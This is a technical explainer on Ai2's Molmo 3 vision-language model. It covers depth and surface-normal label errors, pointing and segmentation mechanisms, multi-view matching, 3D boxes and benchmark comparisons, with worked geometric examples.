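An error in the field of view still changes the estimated direction of a surface. Mistaking a 60° field of view for 90° stretches sideways and vertical distances by a factor of 1.73 relative to depth, so a wall that recedes at 45° appears to recede at only 30°.

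### How depth errors spoil normals

If a sensor measures the depth of *B* as 4.1 metres instead of 4, the wall appears to recede at arctan 1.1, or 47.7°, an error of just under 3°.

If the points are closer together, with *B* at (0.1, 0, 3.1) and *C* at (0, 0.1, 3), the same error of 0.1 metres puts *B* at a depth of 3.2, and the wall appears to recede at arctan 2, or 63.4°. The normal is then off by more than 18°, enough to make the gripper's finger slip if μ is 0.3. An equal error in the opposite direction gives *B* the same depth as *A*, so the wall appears to face the camera squarely and the normal is off by 45°.

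Ai2's depth test tolerates errors up to a factor of 1.25, so a depth of 3.2 metres in place of 3.1 would easily pass. Labels good enough for teaching depth can thus be useless for teaching normals. The normal comes out wrong when the errors differ between neighbouring points, since an error shared by all three points almost cancels out.

Spacing the points widely reduces the problem, but many surfaces are too small or too curved for it. For example, a point one metre from the middle of a chair seat is no longer on the seat. In the 1,000-pixel picture with a 60° field of view, neighbouring pixels at a depth of 3 metres are only about 3.5 millimetres apart, so an error of one millimetre turns the 45° wall's normal by about 7°. Software can fit a plane to many points to average out random errors, but a plane fitted across the edge of a table blends the table with the floor behind it.

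*Revisiting Multi-View Stereo* (2026) presents a network that recovers depth from several photographs. Its training compares normals as well as depths and 3D positions. The paper computes the normals from differences in a depth map and notes that they are ill-defined at the image borders and where valid depth is missing. A border pixel has no neighbour on one side, and a hole in the depth map also affects the normals of the pixels around it.

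Collecting more labels of the same quality may not help. Depth errors of +0.1 and −0.1 metres cancel out, but the angles they produce, 63.4° and 0°, average 31.7° instead of the correct 45°. A model trained on many such labels would tend to learn to predict that slanted surfaces face the camera more squarely than they do.

### Checking the labels point by point

According to 智东西, Ai2 filtered the labels from its more than 30 sources by comparing the depth around the point, other views of the same place, and the results of different estimators.

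Software checks local depth by comparing a point with its neighbours. Depths along a smooth wall might run 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 metres. A reading of 3.12 among them is probably a sensor error. A jump from 3.0 to 5.7 that continues across the following pixels is more likely the edge of an object. A normal computed across that edge is meaningless, even if the depths on both sides are right.

Comparing views requires a second photograph and the positions of both cameras. The software calculates where the point lies in space, where it should appear in the second photograph and at what depth. If the second camera stood one metre closer, a point straight ahead at 5.7 metres should have a depth of 4.7 metres. A depth of 4.7 at that spot in the second depth map supports the label. A depth of 6.5 means the second map shows empty space where the first shows a surface, so at least one measurement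 is wrong. A depth of 3.0 could result from an error or from an object blocking the second camera's view.

The remaining check compares the results of different estimators. It is more useful when their mistakes are more independent. If two estimators each accept one bad label in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only one in a hundred. In practice their mistakes overlap, because the models share many training datasets. A large mirror can make both models and the depth sensor register a room behind the wall. The check is still valuable for single photographs, which have no second view to compare.

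Ai2 then keeps only the points whose labels appear reliable. Filtering by point rather than by picture saves a lot of good data. For example, a photograph of a living room may have inaccurate depth on the window but accurate depth on the floor, so the floor points are still useful for training.

However, points on glass, fur, thin table legs and the edges of objects are likely to fail more often than points on floors and walls, so the model trains on fewer examples of them. If Ai2 chose its test points in the same way, the test also contains few of them, and the model could score well overall and still do badly on the objects that are difficult for robots.

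智东西 describes the same method for DepthPoints, NormPoints and MultiViewPoints, but the three datasets are vulnerable to different errors. For DepthPoints, the main risk is a wrong scale. If every depth in a scene is 30% too long, neighbouring points are still consistent with each other. Different views are also consistent if the software that reconstructed the scene placed the cameras 30% too far apart. Of the three checks, only the comparison with an independent estimate of depth in metres could then expose the mistake.

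The same 30% does no harm in NormPoints, but a few centimetres of noise between neighbours can ruin a label. The local check should therefore matter most for this dataset, and it has to be much stricter than it would for depth alone.

MultiViewPoints trains the model to find a point from one photograph in another, so comparing the views practically produces the label. Points hidden behind an object can be kept here, because "not visible" is a correct answer. It is difficult to confirm that something really hides the point and that the depth isn't wrong.

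### What the filtering gained

Ai2 measured the effect of filtering on its 4B model after the first training stage, using Normal-Eval, its benchmark for surface orientation. The model scored 73.7 with filtered labels, 7.1 points higher than with a mix that included low-quality data. If the score is a percentage of correct answers, filtering removed about a fifth of the errors.

Being more selective produced a substantial gain, which fits the argument that noisy depth skews normals consistently one way instead of scattering them evenly around the true direction. The gain for depth would probably be smaller, since a few centimetres of noise barely change a depth label.

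The comparison is between two mixes of data, so it can't show which of the three checks helped most. Some of the gain might also come from similarities between the training labels and the test labels. For example, geometry models tend to round off sharp edges. A filter that favours points where these models agree could train Molmo 3 to do the same, which would raise its score if the test labels had the same error. Computer-generated scenes would give a cleaner test, because their normals are known exactly.

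### The scores on Normal-Eval

The usual way to score a normal is by the angle between the estimate *n̂* and the true normal *n*, both of length one:

error = arccos(n̂ · n)

Researchers report the average error in degrees or the share of points with an error below a threshold, often 11.25°, 22.5° or 30°. Normal-Eval presumably uses such a share, since higher scores are better, but 智东西 gives the scores without a threshold. The threshold matters because the 18° error in the example above would count as correct at 22.5° but not at 11.25°.

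Ai2 says Molmo 3 outperforms Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at this task. Faisal, relying on other coverage of the release, gives figures of 66.6 for the 8B model and 12.3 for GPT-6 Astra but does not name the benchmark or metric.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 12.3 is very low. A random guess among the directions that face the camera has a chance of roughly 1 − cos α of landing within an angle α of the truth, which is 13% for 30°, 8% for 22.5° and 2% for 11.25°. At a 30° threshold, GPT-6 Astra would be doing no better than chance, yet it seems likely that such a capable model can tell a floor from a wall.

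The coordinate convention may explain part of the 54-point gap. In the axes used above, a floor seen by a camera looking down at 30° has the normal (0, 0.87, −0.5). Much computer-vision software counts downwards as positive, which turns the same normal into (0, −0.87, −0.5). A model that answers in the wrong convention is off by 120° even if it estimates the floor's orientation perfectly. Ai2 may well have stated the convention in its prompt, but Molmo 3 was trained on it. Having each model choose between arrows drawn on the picture would remove this advantage.

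The finished 8B model also scores 7.1 points lower than the 4B model did after the first stage, which is odd. Size is unlikely to be the reason, since the two models differ by no more than 1.3 points on Ai2's depth and distance tests. The second stage may have reduced accuracy somewhat as video and multi-image tasks took up more of the training, though Ai2 kept first-stage samples in the mix to prevent this, and seven points would be a large drop. The figures might also come from different metrics or different sets of pictures.

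Another possibility is that somebody copied the wrong number from Ai2's material. The 66.6 that Faisal reports for the finished 8B model is also the score of the 4B model trained on the mix with low-quality labels. The match could be a coincidence. A copying error is also less likely because GPT-6 Astra's 12.3 must come from a comparison between models, which would normally show the correct figure for Molmo 3 8B right beside it.

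The 66.6 is therefore best treated as provisional. The 73.7 is more reliable because it comes from an experiment whose model, training stage and benchmark are all known. Testing the finished 4B model on Normal-Eval would show directly whether the second stage made it worse at judging which way surfaces face.

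## Pointing at objects and outlining them

Molmo 3 can find objects that a user describes, whereas questions about depth or surface orientation start from a known spot or object. In another Ai2 demonstration, described by 智东西, the model marks every cat in a picture when asked for all the cats, and only the orange one when asked for that. It can also trace a cat's outline.

The earlier Molmo models could point, but they wrote each position as text. In March 2026, Ai2 replaced this method with MolmoPoint, in which the model picks a position directly from its representation of the picture.

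### The cost of writing coordinates

*MolmoPoint: Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Molmo 2 uses eight tokens to write one position: six digits and two spaces. The digits presumably give the horizontal and vertical position on a scale from 0 to 999. For a cat halfway across the picture and a third of the way down, the model would write "500 333". Pointing to twenty cups takes 160 tokens, and the language backbone has to run once for each token.

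The backbone also has to learn how places in the picture correspond to numbers. It receives the picture as a series of image tokens, one crop after another, and a token's place in the series depends on how the software cut up the picture. The model can learn only from examples that orange fur in, say, the 640th token means "500 333". Writing positions as digits makes this harder, because 499 and 500 are neighbours but share no digits, and the training formula treats a near miss no better than a distant one, just as with depths in metres.

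A model that has learned the conversion for one number of crops may fail with another. Clark and colleagues raised the limit to 64 crops for models they had already trained and tested them on software screenshots. Models that write coordinates fell below 10% accuracy, presumably because they couldn't convert the larger number of patches into coordinates. MolmoPoint-8B, the general-purpose version of the new design, improved from 36.4% to 39.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding buttons and other elements in high-resolution screenshots.

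### How MolmoPoint selects a place

MolmoPoint narrows down a position in three steps, with one special token for each. Suppose a user asks it to point to the grey cat. The backbone first produces a patch token. Like every token, this has a hidden state, the vector that the backbone has computed for it, which by now reflects both the question and the picture. A learned matrix turns the hidden state into a query *q*, a list of 512 numbers. Another learned matrix turns the hidden state of each image token *i* into a key *k*ᵢ of the same length. The score of each image token measures how well its key matches the query:

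sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √512

A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

If there were only three image tokens, with scores of 6, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. Training raises the probability of the correct token. In use, the software takes the token with the highest score.

An image token covers four merged patches, a square 28 pixels wide. When the 4,000-pixel photograph from the first section is cut into six crops, the grey cat is also about 28 pixels wide. Selecting the right image token finds the cat, but a dot within that square could still land on the bedspread.

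The backbone next produces a subpatch token, which selects one of the four merged patches. The software compares the token's query with the vision encoder's features from before the merging, which retain detail that the image token has lost. Finally, a location token selects one cell, about 4.7 pixels wide, from a three-by-three grid within the patch.

Clark and colleagues point out that this precision is the same for pictures of any size, whereas a fixed coordinate scale gets coarser as the picture grows. However, the 4.7 pixels are measured on a resized crop. In the 4,000-pixel photograph they correspond to about 16 original pixels, while one step on a scale of 1,000 is only 4. The advantage for very large pictures depends on using more crops, as the specialised version for software interfaces does, training with 48 per image.

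After each selection, the software adds the features of the chosen place to the special token, then feeds the token back into the backbone. This gives the backbone a record of where it has just pointed.

### Pointing at several things

When there are several cats to mark, the model has to avoid marking one twice and stop after the last. MolmoPoint selects image tokens in the order they appear in the input, and the software blocks any that come before the latest selection. MolmoPoint also rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions in the series, so a candidate's score depends partly on its distance from the previous selection.

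Each patch token the model produces would force it to pick a place, even if no score is high, so Clark and colleagues added a "no more points" option that lets it stop. This option has its own learned key and competes with the image tokens. They defined gross overcounting as predicting more than ten points and at least twice the true number. Removing the option raised the rate of gross overcounting in video from 3.6 to 10.3.

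In the same set of experiments, putting the training points in random order instead of a fixed order raised the score on PointBench, a test of pointing in photographs, from 67.8 to 71.2. Clark and colleagues suggest that random order lets the model begin with the easiest object. But it also lowered the two scores for counting in video by 18.0 and 12.2 points, so they kept the fixed order.

The software also forbids two points in the same 14-pixel patch, because such pairs almost always mark the same object twice. As a result, MolmoPoint cannot separately mark two distant birds that fall within one patch. It sometimes miscounts by one when there are many similar objects, and in one published example it misses a plate.

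### Results against text coordinates

The table compares the two methods in models of the same size. The figures are from Clark and colleagues.

| Test | Text coordinates | Selection tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PointBench, photographs (%) | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| PixMo-Points, photographs (F1) | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, screenshots (%) | 52.3 | 60.2 |
| OSWorldG, screenshots (%) | 66.1 | 70.0 |
| Molmo2-VideoPoint, video (F1) | 38.4 | 36.2 |

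The results for photographs and video compare Molmo 2 8B with MolmoPoint-8B. Clark and colleagues trained both on nearly the same data, but changed the batch size and adjusted the data mixture slightly for MolmoPoint. The screenshot rows are a fairer test because the two models in them learned from the same set of about 36,000 synthetic screenshots. Those rows also show a gain of 7.9 points on high-resolution screenshots, where a coordinate scale should work least well.

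The evidence for video is less clear. The F1 score fell, but people who compared 470 pairs of results preferred MolmoPoint's in 188 cases and Molmo 2's in 130, with 152 ties. In a smaller training run, removing the selection tokens lowered the tracking F1 score by 4.6 points.

The new method is also easier to learn. When trained on 8,192 of the nearly half a million examples, MolmoPoint scored about 20 points higher than the text version. With very few examples it did worse, probably because its matrices start untrained, while the backbone has already been trained to write digits. Ai2's release announcement, *MolmoPoint* (2026), argues that treating pointing as text generation may be the wrong abstraction. The results support this, at least for still images. They also matter for Molmo 3 because its training budget has to cover many other skills.

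### From a point to a mask

Molmo 3 keeps the special tokens, and its pointing head probably works much like MolmoPoint's. Both Molmo 3 8B and MolmoPoint-8B start from Qwen3-8B. Ai2's model card *MolmoPoint-8B* explains that the software records how it cuts up the picture, then uses that record to convert the selected tokens back into pixel positions.

The larger change is that Molmo 3 produces masks itself, which Faisal calls "native" segmentation. When Clark and colleagues needed masks to score MolmoPoint's tracking, they passed its points to SAM 2, a segmentation model from Meta. This works, but a point can be ambiguous. A dot on the grey cat's ear could mean the ear, the head or the whole cat, and SAM 2 doesn't receive the user's words, which would make this clear.

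A common way to do this resembles the selection of a patch. As *PartLLM* (2026) explains, many vision-language models produce a special token whose hidden state serves as a handle for a mask. The hidden state for "the orange cat" describes what to outline. *Qwen-3D* (2026), which covers a model for both 2D and 3D scenes, gets its masks from the dot product between a query for each object and the features of the picture. In a typical version, the probability that location *x* belongs to the object is

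m(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q · f(x)))

where *q* is the object's query and *f*(*x*) is the feature vector at that location. The mask consists of all locations where *m* is above 0.5.

When the model selects a patch, the probabilities of all image tokens add up to one, so a higher probability for one token lowers the others, and the model picks only one. For a mask, the software decides yes or no separately at each location, so thousands of locations can belong to the same cat. If the grey cat sits behind a chair, the mask can include the parts of the cat on both sides of the chair leg.

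Molmo 3's segmentation head presumably follows this general pattern, though its details may differ. Its masks have to be finer than the encoder's grid. The grey cat is only two patches wide, so a mask made of whole patches would be a block with no ears or tail. Segmentation heads usually enlarge the grid of features before comparing it with the query, often using finer features from the picture. Some systems use a separately pretrained network for this, while MolmoPoint's pointing needs only a few small matrices.

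### Scoring points and masks

Suppose a picture contains ten cups. A model places nine points, of which eight land on different cups and one lands on a bowl. Precision is the share of points that are correct, 8/9 or 0.89. Recall is the share of cups found, 8/10 or 0.80. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers. A model that placed 30 points and hit all ten cups would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.33, so its F1 would be 0.50.

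Researchers can compute F1 over a whole benchmark, or compute it for each picture and average the results. On the original PixMo-Points test, MolmoPoint-8B had a precision of 89.3, a recall of 90.4 and an F1 of 89.2. The harmonic mean of precision and recall can't be lower than both, so this F1 must be an average over pictures. A picture with one cup then counts as much as a picture with forty, and errors in crowded scenes have less influence on the score.

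The usual measure for masks is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true masks share divided by the area they cover together. If each mask has 1,000 pixels and they share 900, the IoU is 900/1,100, or 0.82. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all cases. The same error in an outline lowers the IoU more for small objects. If the predicted outline of a square object is one pixel too far out on every side, the IoU is 0.99 for an object 280 pixels wide and 0.87 for one 28 pixels wide.

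Neither formula has a natural value when the object is absent. If a user asks for a dog in the picture of the cats and the model correctly marks nothing, the IoU is 0/0. The tester has to set a rule for images without the object or leave them out, but leaving them out would hide a tendency to outline a cat when asked for a dog.

### The scores

Ai2's benchmark for both skills is PixMoPoints-Eval2. For masks it also used SACo/Gold, part of a benchmark from Meta. Local Model Watch and 智东西 give these results:

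| Test | Molmo 3 8B | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| PixMoPoints-Eval2, pointing (F1) | 86.8 | Gemini 4 Argon 89.0, GPT-6 Astra 83.4 |
| PixMoPoints-Eval2, masks (mIoU) | 68.7 | Gemini 4 Argon 69.5 |
| SACo/Gold, masks (mIoU) | 84.0 | SAM 3 92.2, Molmo 3 4B 82.8 |

Molmo 3 8B scores 3.4 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at pointing and 2.2 points lower than Gemini 4 Argon. In an announcement quoted by らぼまる, Ai2 also says that Molmo 3 leads general-purpose open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B, at 2D pointing. This is a good result for a model of its size, but much weaker than its 21-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in depth estimation.

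General models have improved quickly at this task. In the March results on the original PixMo-Points, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 31.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 77.8, against 89.2 for MolmoPoint-8B. The gap between Ai2's model and OpenAI's was more than 50 points then and is about three on Ai2's new benchmark, though the tests are different and their scores aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the improvement is that AI agents that operate computers have to find the right button in a screenshot, which gives large companies a commercial reason to train for pointing. They have less reason to train models to estimate an object's distance in metres, so Molmo 3's large leads in 3D may partly reflect what other developers have chosen to work on.

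Gemini 4 Argon's lead in segmentation is only 0.8 points and may come entirely from finding more of the objects. We can estimate how well each model outlines the objects it finds by dividing its mIoU by its F1, which gives 0.79 for Molmo 3 8B and 0.78 for Gemini 4 Argon. This estimate is crude, since F1 also penalises extra points and Ai2 may average the two measures differently, but it gives no sign that Molmo 3 draws worse outlines.

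The 8B model beats the 4B by 1.2 points on SACo/Gold but is slightly behind it on depth and distance. A larger language backbone may help more with matching words to objects than with estimating distances, though a difference this small is weak evidence.

### SAM 3, the specialist

SAM 3 is Meta's model for finding, outlining and tracking objects. A user gives it a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", or draws a box around an example, and it outlines every matching object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes training data with 4 million different phrases and 52 million high-quality masks, plus a far larger synthetic set. AI models proposed phrases and masks, people and other AI models checked them, and people corrected the masks that failed.

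To handle phrases that describe absent objects, one part of SAM 3 estimates the probability that the phrase matches anything in the picture. The rest of the network scores each candidate region on the assumption that a match exists, and SAM 3 multiplies the two numbers. If a tabby-coloured cushion scores 0.9 but the probability that there is a striped cat in the room is 0.1, the cushion's final score is 0.09 and SAM 3 discards it. Separating the two estimates helps because deciding whether an object is present requires the whole picture, while drawing its edge requires only local detail.

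SAM 3 has a substantial lead of 8.2 points on SACo/Gold. Molmo 3 8B could fall that far behind by drawing every outline slightly less accurately, or by matching SAM 3's outlines on most objects but missing about 9% completely. Loose outlines are a nuisance in photo editing, but a robot can often cope with them, whereas it can't pick up a cup that the model has missed.

Meta built both SAM 3 and SACo/Gold, so SAM 3 has the same kind of advantage on this benchmark that Molmo 3 has on Ai2's own tests. The benchmark also uses only short noun phrases. Carion and colleagues say that SAM 3 isn't designed for long descriptions or for requests that require reasoning, such as "the cup that would fall if someone pulled the tablecloth". Molmo 3 accepts free-form instructions of this kind and can then say how far away the cup is, but SACo/Gold tests neither ability.

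A developer can get some of the same flexibility by putting a language model in front of SAM 3. Carion and colleagues report that this combination is straightforward and handles more complex requests. But the language model has to turn the request into a noun phrase, and "white cup" would select every white cup on the table, so it then needs another step to choose among the masks. Molmo 3 has the advantage of doing this within one model, though the combination could well be more accurate when exact outlines matter.

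SAM 3 is also fast, taking 30 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip to process a picture with more than 100 objects. MolmoPoint's format needs 300 tokens just to place 100 points, and the language backbone has to run again for each token. SAM 3 is the better choice for outlining every apple on a conveyor belt, where the request is always the same two words.

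## Finding the same point in another view and drawing 3D boxes

智东西 describes a demonstration in which Molmo 3 receives three views of one room and has to find the same grey cat in each. It marks the cat in two views and answers "not visible" for the other, where something blocks the cat.

This case is easy because only one of the cats is grey, so a model could recognise it in each picture separately without relating the views. The task is harder when the target is a spot on a blank wall, or on one of four identical chairs, because the model has to work out how the views fit together. A robot with one camera on the wall and another on its wrist needs this ability if a user marks a cup in the wall camera's picture and the robot has to reach for it using the wrist camera.

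### Where the point should appear

Geometry gives the correct answer to anyone who knows the positions of both cameras and the depth of the point. Let *P*₁ be the position of the point relative to the first camera, *t* the position of the second camera in the same axes, and *R* the rotation from the first camera's axes to the second's. The position of the point relative to the second camera is

P₂ = R(P₁ − t)

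Suppose the point is 4 metres straight ahead of the first camera, so *P*₁ is (0, 0, 4). The second camera stands 1 metre to the right and faces the same way, so *t* is (1, 0, 0) and *R* changes nothing. *P*₂ is then (−1, 0, 4), which is 1 metre left of the second camera's axis. With a focal length of 866 pixels, the pinhole formula gives

u − c = 866 × (−1) / 4 ≈ −217

so the point appears about 217 pixels left of the centre.

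Turning the second camera 14° to the left would centre the point. Turning it more than 16° to the right would push the point out of the picture, since a 60° field of view extends only 30° to each side. Software also has to check that the point is in front of the camera, because the formula can give a position inside the picture for a point behind it. For example, a point 1 metre behind the camera and 10 centimetres to the left gets a position 87 pixels right of centre.

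A point inside the frame may still be hidden. To check, the software compares the point's depth of 4 metres with the depth the second camera measures at the same pixel. If the camera also measures 4 metres, it sees the point. If it measures 2.5 metres, something such as the back of a chair is in the way, and the correct answer is "not visible".

Two depths rarely match exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. When a camera looks across a floor from a height of 1.5 metres, one row of pixels covers about 1 centimetre of depth at a distance of 4 metres and about 8 centimetres at 10 metres. A tolerance of 2 centimetres would make some visible parts of the far floor count as hidden. With a tolerance of 20 centimetres, a point on the wall would count as visible even behind a cushion 10 centimetres thick.

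### Matching without camera positions

Molmo 3 apparently doesn't receive most of this information, since neither Local Model Watch nor Faisal lists camera positions among the model's inputs. The geometry provides the correct answers for training and testing, but the model has to find the match from the pictures.

Knowing the camera positions would narrow the search. In the example above, the point stays on the middle row, and its column depends only on its depth. It appears 433 pixels left of centre if its depth is 2 metres, 217 if it is 4 and 87 if it is 10. A system given the camera positions but not the depth would have to search only the left half of that row, instead of the whole picture.

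Traditional software solves this by finding distinctive details in both photographs, such as the corners of a picture frame, and matching them by appearance. If the software knows the focal length, five good matches are in principle enough to calculate how the camera turned and in which direction it moved, but not how far. Two photographs of the dollhouse taken 10 centimetres apart can be identical to two photographs of the full-size room taken 1 metre apart.

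Molmo 3 has to learn something equivalent from examples. Its language backbone receives the image tokens from all the views in one sequence, so attention can relate the corner of a table in one picture to similar patches in another. Patches on a blank wall all look alike, so the model has to rely on surrounding cues, such as the distance to the door frame.

Good depth estimates would help but wouldn't be enough. If a model estimated the depth in the example as 4.8 metres instead of 4, it would pass Ai2's depth test. But even with perfect knowledge of the cameras, it would place the point 180 pixels left of centre instead of 217. At that distance the error is about 17 centimetres, enough to put the point on the table beside a cup instead of on the cup. The model can correct such an error by checking what the spot looks like.

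### Training on hidden points

In MultiViewPoints, Ai2's training dataset for this skill, a faulty depth reading in the second view can look like an object blocking the point. Software can tell the two apart by projecting the surface it found in the second view back into the first. In the example, the surface at 2.5 metres lies 0.625 metres left of the second camera's axis, which is 0.375 metres right of the first camera's. It should appear 130 pixels right of centre in the first view, also at a depth of 2.5 metres. If the first depth map shows that depth there, the chair is real. If it shows a wall 5 metres away, the 2.5-metre reading was probably false and the point may be visible.

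The mix of visible and hidden points in the training data also matters. If the target is almost always visible, the model will learn to point somewhere even when it is hidden, but with too many hidden points, the model will learn to report difficult matches as hidden. The most useful examples are probably those near the edge of an obstacle, where a correct answer requires a fairly exact estimate of how the view changes.

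All of this assumes that nothing moved between the photographs. If the grey cat leaves the bed after the first picture, the calculation still places it on the bed in the second, and a model trained on that label would learn to point to the empty bed. Comparing depths would catch some of these errors. The safest sources are photographs of still scenes and photographs that several cameras took at the same moment, so stationary things like walls and furniture are likely to supply far more of the labels than things that move.

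### MVP-Eval and CrossPoint

Ai2 built two benchmarks for multi-view pointing. 2D MVP-Eval tests whether a model finds the matching position in the other pictures and recognises when the point isn't visible. 3D MVP-Eval tests multi-view pointing in three dimensions, so the model must also get the depth right. In the example, a model could select exactly the right pixel in the second picture but estimate a depth of 4.8 metres instead of 4. Its 2D answer would be perfect, but its 3D answer would be (−1.2, 0, 4.8) instead of (−1, 0, 4), a miss of 82 centimetres.

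A second view can improve the depth estimate. If the camera moves 1 metre sideways and the point shifts by 217 pixels in the image, the point's depth is 866 × 1 / 217, or 4 metres. A one-pixel error changes the result by only 2 centimetres. However, the calculation also depends on how far the camera moved, which Molmo 3 has to estimate, and a 20% error in that distance makes the depth 20% wrong.

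According to Local Model Watch, Molmo 3 8B scored 83.0 on 2D MVP-Eval, compared with 68.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 63.7 for Gemini 4 Argon. 智东西 reports that the model also came first among the vision-language models on 3D MVP-Eval, but gives no scores. Ai2's claim, as らぼまる quotes it, also covers only "the evaluated vision-language models", so a specialised network for matching points between photographs might do better.

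Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly higher than Molmo 3 8B on CrossPoint, a test from outside Ai2, finding the corresponding point 92.2% of the time compared with 90.1%. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. But Gemini 4 Argon trails by 19.3 points on Ai2's benchmark, so the difference between the two results needs some explanation.

The most likely explanation is that Ai2's benchmark, 2D MVP-Eval, also scores visibility, while the CrossPoint result is only for pointing at the match. Suppose that 30% of the questions in 2D MVP-Eval concerned hidden points, and that a model with 92.2% accuracy on visible points never answered "not visible". It would get 64.5% of the questions right, close to Gemini 4 Argon's 63.7. The 30% is invented, and Ai2 may combine position and visibility differently, but the calculation shows that a model could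 be excellent at matching and still score badly.

Ai2's results for pointing within one picture also suggest that Gemini 4 Argon has little trouble placing points. It beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.6 points on that task but scored 4.5 points lower on 2D MVP-Eval. Other differences could contribute to the lower score, such as wider changes of viewpoint in Ai2's pictures or a stricter limit on how far a point may land from the target. Molmo 3 also benefited from training on Ai2's version of the task. Separate scores for visible and hidden points would show how much each factor matters.

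If the model outputs "not visible", a robot can move its camera and look again, but if the model points at the chair that hides the cup, the robot may reach for the chair.

### What a 3D box contains

Molmo 3 can also draw a 3D bounding box to show how much space an object takes up, whereas a point gives only its position. Local Model Watch says the model can produce boxes from free-form instructions, so a user could ask for "the chair nearest the window" instead of choosing from a fixed list of object types.

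Nine numbers define a box: three for its centre *C*, three for its width, height and depth (*w*, *h* and *d*), and three for its rotation. Its eight corners are at

C + R(±w/2, ±h/2, ±d/2)

where *R* is now the rotation of the box and each sign can be plus or minus. To draw the box on the photograph, software projects each corner with the pinhole formula and joins them with lines.

An image shows at most three faces of a box, so the model has to infer the rest. If a cabinet faces the camera squarely at eye level, the image may look the same whether the cabinet is 40 or 60 centimetres deep. The model then has to rely on the usual depth of similar cabinets or on clues such as a gap beside the wall.

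Rotation causes a different problem. Two angles can describe the same box, because turning it 180° around its vertical axis leaves it in the same space. Developers have to choose one convention so that the training data doesn't contain contradictory answers. Molmo 3 presumably writes a box's numbers as text, as it does with depth, which makes angles awkward because 1° and 359° are only 2° apart but look very different as digits.

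### The data behind the boxes

To label a photograph with 3D boxes, people typically use measurements from a depth sensor or laser scanner, which show the scene from all sides. They draw a box around the points that belong to a car or sofa, and software projects the box into the photograph. Laser measurements give the position in metres, but people still have to guess the size of any parts the scanner couldn't reach.

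Cars and sofas nearly always stand upright, so many datasets record only the rotation around the vertical axis. A model trained only on these datasets would get little training on a bicycle lying on its side or a laptop with its screen tilted back. None of the five new Ai2 datasets that 智东西 names is specifically for boxes, so the training boxes may come mainly from older collections of interiors and street scenes. If so, Molmo 3 should be most reliable on furniture and traffic.

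### Scoring a box

Researchers score a 3D box by its IoU, as they do a mask, but use volumes instead of areas. If a model overestimates every distance by 10%, it will predict that a cube one metre wide, centred 4 metres straight ahead of the camera, is 1.1 metres wide and centred at 4.4 metres. The true cube extends from 3.5 to 4.5 metres from the camera, and the predicted one from 3.85 to 4.95. Their overlap is 0.65 metres thick and has a volume of 0.65 cubic metres. The union is 1 + 1.331 − 0.65, or 1.681 cubic metres, so the IoU is 0.39. Researchers often count a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.25 or 0.5, so this one would be correct only at the lower threshold.

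An overestimate of 20% lowers the IoU to 0.12, although the centre's depth would still pass Ai2's depth test. Small objects are harder still, and for a cup 10 centimetres wide at the same distance, an overestimate of just 3% leaves no overlap.

None of these errors would be visible in a demonstration picture. As with the dollhouse, scaling every distance by the same factor leaves the corners of the box at the same pixels. A box that fits a chair perfectly on screen can still be half a metre behind it. Only measurements in metres can reveal that error, so a numerical benchmark matters more for boxes than for masks.

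An error in rotation usually lowers the IoU less. Turning a cube by 45° around its vertical axis leaves an IoU of 0.71. For a sofa twice as long as it is deep, a 90° turn lowers the IoU to 0.33.

### Comparison with specialist detectors

Neither 智东西 nor Local Model Watch gives Molmo 3's score on Ai2's new benchmark for 3D object detection or compares the model with WildDet3D, which Ai2 lists as a separate collection. The name WildDet3D suggests a system that detects objects in 3D "in the wild", meaning in ordinary pictures from many settings.

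It's unclear from Molmo 3's other results how such a comparison would turn out. Molmo 3 is well ahead of the specialists at estimating depth, which should help it place a box at the right distance. But it trails SAM 3 at outlining objects, and accurate depth doesn't help with an object the model fails to detect. Molmo 3 also has to share its parameters among many tasks, while a specialist detector can use its whole network to predict boxes.

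If a camera has a depth sensor, developers can give Molmo 3 the optional depth map, which should reduce the largest source of error. The sensor measures the distance to the front of the object in metres, so the model mainly has to estimate how far the object extends behind its visible surface.

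## Answering questions about space, images and video

Software can use a depth in metres or the corners of a 3D box, but people are more likely to ask which chair is nearer the door, or whether someone on the sofa can see the television. To answer, a model has to find the objects, work out which distances or directions matter, compare them and put the result into words.

Suppose a door stands 5 metres in front of the camera and 1.5 metres to the right. A wooden chair is also 5 metres in front, but 0.5 metres to the left, so it is 2 metres from the door. A red chair is 2.5 metres in front and 1 metre to the right, about 2.55 metres from the door. The wooden chair is closer to the door, but the red chair looks closer to it in the photograph. With a focal length of 866 pixels and the camera 1 metre above the floor, the foot of the wooden chair appears 346 pixels from the foot of the door, and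 the foot of the red chair appears 194 pixels from it.

This question is easier than estimating depth in one respect. A model that overestimates every distance by 30% fails Ai2's depth test at every point, but it still answers this question correctly, because it puts the chairs 2.6 and 3.3 metres from the door and keeps them in the right order. The dollhouse problem doesn't arise either, because the same chair is nearer the door in the dollhouse.

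To answer a question about another viewpoint, the model also has to convert positions from the camera's viewpoint to the new one. Suppose a sofa 5 metres straight ahead faces the camera, and a lamp stands 3 metres in front of the camera and 1 metre to the right. For someone on the sofa, the lamp is 2 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. The calculation is the same as for a second camera turned 180 degrees, but the model has no photograph from that second position. To determine whether the person can see the television, the model also has to check whether anything blocks the line between them, including the parts of furniture that face away from the camera.

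Ordinary language is also ambiguous. "Left of the sofa" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person sitting on it. The centre of a long table can be 2 metres from the door while its edge is half a metre away, so whether the table is the nearest piece of furniture depends on which point you measure from.

### Making questions from 3D scenes

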